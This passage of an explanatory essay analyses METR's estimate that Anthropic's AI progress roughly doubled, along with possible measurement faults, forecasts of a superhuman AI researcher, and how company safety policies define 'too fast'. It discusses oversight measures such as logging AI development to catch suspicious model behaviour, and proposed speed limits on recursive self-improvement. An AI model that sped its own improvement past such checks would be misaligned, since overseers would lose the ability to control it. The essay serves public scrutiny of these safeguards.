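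The jump probably explains some of the year's gain but not all of it. If it explained all of it, later models would have improved at the old rate, along a line 5.8 points higher. As Zvi argued, the unreleased models don't fit that pattern. In dprkay's refits, which allow for both a jump and a change of slope, the later models still improve at 1.63 times the old rate. This lower ratio is the better one for extending METR's trend into 2027 if Anthropic seems unlikely to make another such jump soon.

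Anthropic's smaller models, those outside the Mythos class, have been improving by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. If both trends continued, the smaller models would eventually overtake the Mythos models. Perhaps Anthropic trained the smaller models on the outputs of Mythos, which would let them catch up quickly. In that case, some of their apparent acceleration would be temporary.

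dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached two. They also warn that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

### Faulty scores and a faulty scale

The ratio is sensitive to errors near the bend, where one line ends and the other begins. Anthropic gained about 24.5 points at the old rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and 28.8 in the next year. If its models scored 3 points too low around October 2025, the correct slopes would be 17.4 points a year before the bend and 25.8 after it, and the ratio would fall from 1.86 to 1.48. If every model before the bend scored 3 points too low, the earlier slope would not change, and the ratio would be 1.66.

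Three points is about the margin of error for a single model on the public index. One model's score is likely to be off by that much, but the fitted line would move that far only if the scores of several neighbouring models were off in the same direction. This could happen if Anthropic tested its older models with a worse harness or gave them less time to reason. Rerunning all the models under today's conditions would fix this, but only Anthropic can do that for its internal tests.

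Tuning to the benchmarks is harder to rule out. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are internal, so their questions are less likely to leak into training data from the web. But Anthropic both chooses those benchmarks and trains Claude, and its training teams may focus on what the benchmarks measure. If they began to do so more in late 2025, the line would steepen without an equal gain in general ability. METR thinks Anthropic's models may be less tuned than its rivals', but the slope ratio depends on whether Anthropic's own tuning changed over time. Tests that the training teams never see would show whether it did.

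*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions set the index's intervals, so the scale itself may also be distorted. But this distortion would affect every company whose models crossed the same level at about the same time, so it could explain the whole field's acceleration, by a factor of 1.4, more easily than the further difference between Anthropic and the field. That difference needs another explanation, such as Anthropic's slow start, the jump to Mythos or a real advantage from using AI. A sceptic would need to combine at least two faults to explain away the full factor of 1.9.

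### How a doubling became a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, which predicts when AI will automate AI research, used it to revise its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's figures imply AI alone sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. That would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025.

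The conversion combines METR's doubling with its guess of 80%. If separate causes multiply each other's effects, the speedup due to AI is

(overall speedup)^(AI's share) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

Adding the effects instead of multiplying them gives almost the same result, a speedup of 1.72, because 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's slope ratio is 0.72. The result depends much more on the two inputs.

| Overall speedup | 50% due to AI | 80% due to AI | 100% due to AI |
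|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 2.41 | 3 |

METR said it would not be surprised by either 1.3 or 3, so even with the share fixed at 80%, the speedup due to AI could be anything from 1.2 to 2.4.

The conversion also assumes that the old rate contained no help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research by 10% before October 2025, the speedup compared with a world without AI would be about 1.9 rather than 1.7. But 1.7 would be too high if progress on judgement and other vague tasks hasn't accelerated, because it would then cover only part of what a company needs to automate its research.

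The estimate shocked the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance that progress would be sped up by at least 1.7 times in November 2026 at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

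One of the forecasters' methods starts with thousands of simulated futures from the existing model and keeps only those in which AI's speedup has reached 1.7 by November 2026. In half of these, AI becomes a superhuman researcher by February 2027. When the forecasters also require the speedup to have been only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates are later. A simpler method, which extends the recent trend without further acceleration, gives a date in the second half of 2027.

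A very low prior chance is a reason to question both the model and the measurement. If a 1.7-fold speedup really had a 4% chance, METR's evidence would have to be 24 times as likely with such a speedup as without one to raise that chance to 50%. The published evidence isn't that strong, because hiring, a jump in model size or a slow start could have produced much of the same graph. The redacted evidence may be strong enough, but the forecasters had to take METR's word for it. Their old model may also have been unreliable, in which case the 4% was too low. Lifland and colleagues explore several ways it may have been wrong but reach no firm conclusion.

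## What happens when a safety rule depends on the rate?

Some AI companies have policies that call for stronger precautions once progress reaches a certain speed. A difference that would hardly matter to a forecaster, such as whether Anthropic's slope ratio is 1.9 or 2.1, can therefore matter for safety. Anthropic's threshold is twice the old rate, a slope ratio of 2. METR estimates the company's ratio at 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it's unclear whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

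### Three definitions of "too fast"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic would "observe or expect" capability to improve at double the baseline rate.

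The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply effective compute by 81, so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in a year rather than 18-fold. Anthropic therefore measures progress on a logarithmic scale. If training compute still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, three times its old pace on that scale.

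Effective compute is only an example, though. Anthropic doesn't name the index that should measure overall capability, say how confident it must be, or require the faster pace to last for any set length of time. The three generations apply only to the baseline.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a much higher speed. AI self-improvement becomes "Critical" if a model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. A superhuman research agent would also qualify. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a level for AI that has helped to make progress substantially faster than historical rates, but it gives no number.

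| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 times | 5 times | "Substantially" faster |
| Vertical axis | Overall capability, no index named | Model generations | AI progress, no measure named |
| Baseline | Higher of expected and fastest past rates without much AI help | 2024 | Historical rates, no dates given |
| Required duration | None stated | Several months | None stated |
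| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |

A company moving at twice its 2024 pace could meet Anthropic's definition, would fall far short of OpenAI's, and might or might not meet Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's definition measures weeks between models, but it still requires a scale with equal intervals, because someone has to decide whether a new model is as big a step as the one from o1 to o3.

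### One recent slope, several answers

Recent models have gained 28.8 points a year on Anthropic's index. That is at least double the old rate only if the old rate was 14.4 points a year or less. The table compares three possible baselines and shows how the result changes if recent points represent slightly more or less capability than earlier ones.

| Baseline | Points a year | Ratio if all points are equal | If recent points are worth 10% more | If recent points are worth 10% less |
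|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's line for record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 2.12 | 2.33 | 1.91 |
| Trend up to the bend in late 2025 | 15.5 | 1.86 | 2.04 | 1.67 |
| An imaginary faster stretch of three generations | 20 | 1.44 | 1.58 | 1.30 |

The first two baselines are both real fits to Anthropic's models, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold (assuming both use the same edition of the index). The third row matters because Anthropic must beat its fastest sustained pace, not its average. A company that had once improved quickly without AI would have to improve much faster to reach its own threshold than one that had always been slow.

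A 10% distortion of the scale is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult METR assumed the tasks were. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so better statistics alone wouldn't settle whether Anthropic had reached two.

The rate Anthropic would have expected without AI is even harder to establish, because it can't be observed, and honest people could disagree about it indefinitely. Suppose more staff and compute would have raised progress from 15.5 to 18 points a year even without AI. The threshold for doubling would then be 36 points a year, and a slope of 28.8 would be only 1.6 times the baseline.

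OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a narrower measure, for the vertical axis. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, it published the perplexity trend for its pre-trained models and proposed using the measure to pace development. A model with a perplexity of 27 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. Developers could all calculate perplexity on the same text, but it would miss most of the gains from later training, including reinforcement learning. They would also have to agree whether to use perplexity or its logarithm, since the choice can change the measured speed of progress.

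### From "less than two" to "met"

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In February 2026 it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument, because Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

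METR read both versions and calculated from figures in the private one that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". That wording was correct but misleading, because nobody can measure the speed of AI progress to within 2%, and a reader could easily have taken "less than two" to mean 1.3. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

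METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who saw only the public evidence, thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it by early November. This is compatible with the researchers' view, since the two dates are almost four months apart.

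Anthropic changed its position while it was preparing to sell shares. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus, beginning with the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Date | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
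| 9 November | Its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and what it expected from future models |

The 9 November statement comes from the model's system card and the others from the prospectus. The last two statements don't contradict each other, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so the prospectus's phrase "may imminently meet" was weak evidence of speed by itself. The later determination is stronger evidence because Anthropic reached it by applying its own policy.

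Anthropic didn't publish the calculation with it. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from describing forecasts for future models. McCandlish's promised analysis was also meant to cover the company's position under the policy, according to his statement in ETV Bharat. Outsiders need that analysis more when a threshold counts as met because of a forecast, since there are no test scores yet to check the forecast against.

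### What the threshold sets in motion

Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically oblige Anthropic to stop. In an earlier version of the policy, the company pledged to stop training any model above a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026.

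The July policy instead lists work that Anthropic plans to do at the threshold whatever its competitors do. The company would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It would pursue ambitious security research, and its own testers would have to get better at bypassing its safeguards than everyone in its bug-bounty programme combined. Whether Anthropic must also delay development depends partly on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that none of them will soon have a comparable model, it commits to delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy also recommends stricter safety measures for the whole industry, and Anthropic makes commitments aimed at following them when it is confident that other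 relevant developers are too. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause but doesn't promise one.

Once a model is over the threshold, Anthropic must obtain an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it. The reviewers would see nearly everything, and Anthropic would ask them to comment publicly within 30 days, so outsiders could notice the change. In August the review was still optional. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested one but had not.

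However, the rule on external review applies to models, while the determination of 10 November was about the overall pace. If Anthropic maintains that no individual model has crossed the threshold, it could argue that the rule doesn't yet apply. Its summary of plans for the threshold includes external review, so this would be a poor argument, but a clearer rule would prevent it.

### A fixed number or a judgement?

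Anthropic gives two main reasons for avoiding stricter rules. It can't specify years in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. And if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models.

Critics reply that people trusted the policy because it seemed binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) defends the change and points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, including when competitors made no similar commitments. But a commenter on the post recalled that nearly every Anthropic employee they had spoken to about the policy called it an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. If a company can weaken a rule when it becomes difficult to keep, outsiders can't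 rely on it in the situation it was written for.

With a fixed number, the company has to explain itself when it gets close. Without the factor of two, METR would have had no specific claim to check, and Anthropic could have kept describing its research as "significantly faster". But a number can create bad incentives when a lot depends on it. If a ratio of 2.01 stopped all training and 1.99 stopped nothing, Anthropic would have a strong reason to prefer a baseline of 15.5 to one of 13.6. Milder consequences reduce that temptation but also make the threshold less of a restraint.

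A company could keep the number and limit these problems by choosing the index, the models and the baseline period in advance and having an outside evaluator do the calculation. It could also set several thresholds instead of one, for example by starting comprehensive logging at a ratio of 1.3, requiring external review at 1.6 and delaying new training at 2. Anthropic says that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures may be sensible.

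### How long to wait for proof

Suppose a company that used to gain 15.5 points a year suddenly doubles its pace. After three months, its newest model is only about four points above the old trend, little more than the margin of error for a single model. After six months the gap is nearly eight points, which is easier to detect, but by then the company has made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

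Reporting adds more delay. METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. At double the old pace, more than seven months of ordinary progress would happen in that time. Anthropic must also report within 30 days if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, but the company has to notice the greater risk first.

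The words "or expect" in Anthropic's threshold are useful because they let the company act on a forecast before benchmark scores confirm it. They also make errors more likely. Ho and colleagues' method detected accelerations in more than a third of simulations that had none.

How much evidence to demand depends on the cost of each mistake. If C is the cost of precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and L is the loss from failing to take them when they were needed, the company should act when the probability of a real doubling exceeds

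C ÷ (C + L).

If L is five times C, it should act once the probability reaches 17%. Researchers who thought Anthropic probably hadn't crossed the threshold in July could therefore have supported treating it as crossed. Someone who put the probability at 40%, for example, would have had good reason to act. Logging and outside review are cheap enough to justify on weak evidence. A long halt costs much more, so it needs a higher probability or a larger possible loss.

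### Limits that don't need a slope

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different kind of limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. He argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely, but that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

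As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

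The company can apply a waiting period without measuring the rate of progress. It only has to decide whether a new model is better than the existing ones, which an ordinal scale can show. The waiting period also has more effect as research speeds up. A 14-day wait is about 8% of a six-month interval between models, but almost a quarter of a two-month one.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. On this arithmetic, he is right that Anthropic's own limit would add little time. Amodei calls the limit an experiment and a small first step, and the company may lengthen it.

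Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either measure. Only the company knew the original training date, and it decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. The first problem is fairly simple to solve, because an evaluator working inside the company could confirm when training started and when staff began using each model. The exemption is harder to police, since a better tool for finding faults in a model can also help researchers make the next one more capable.
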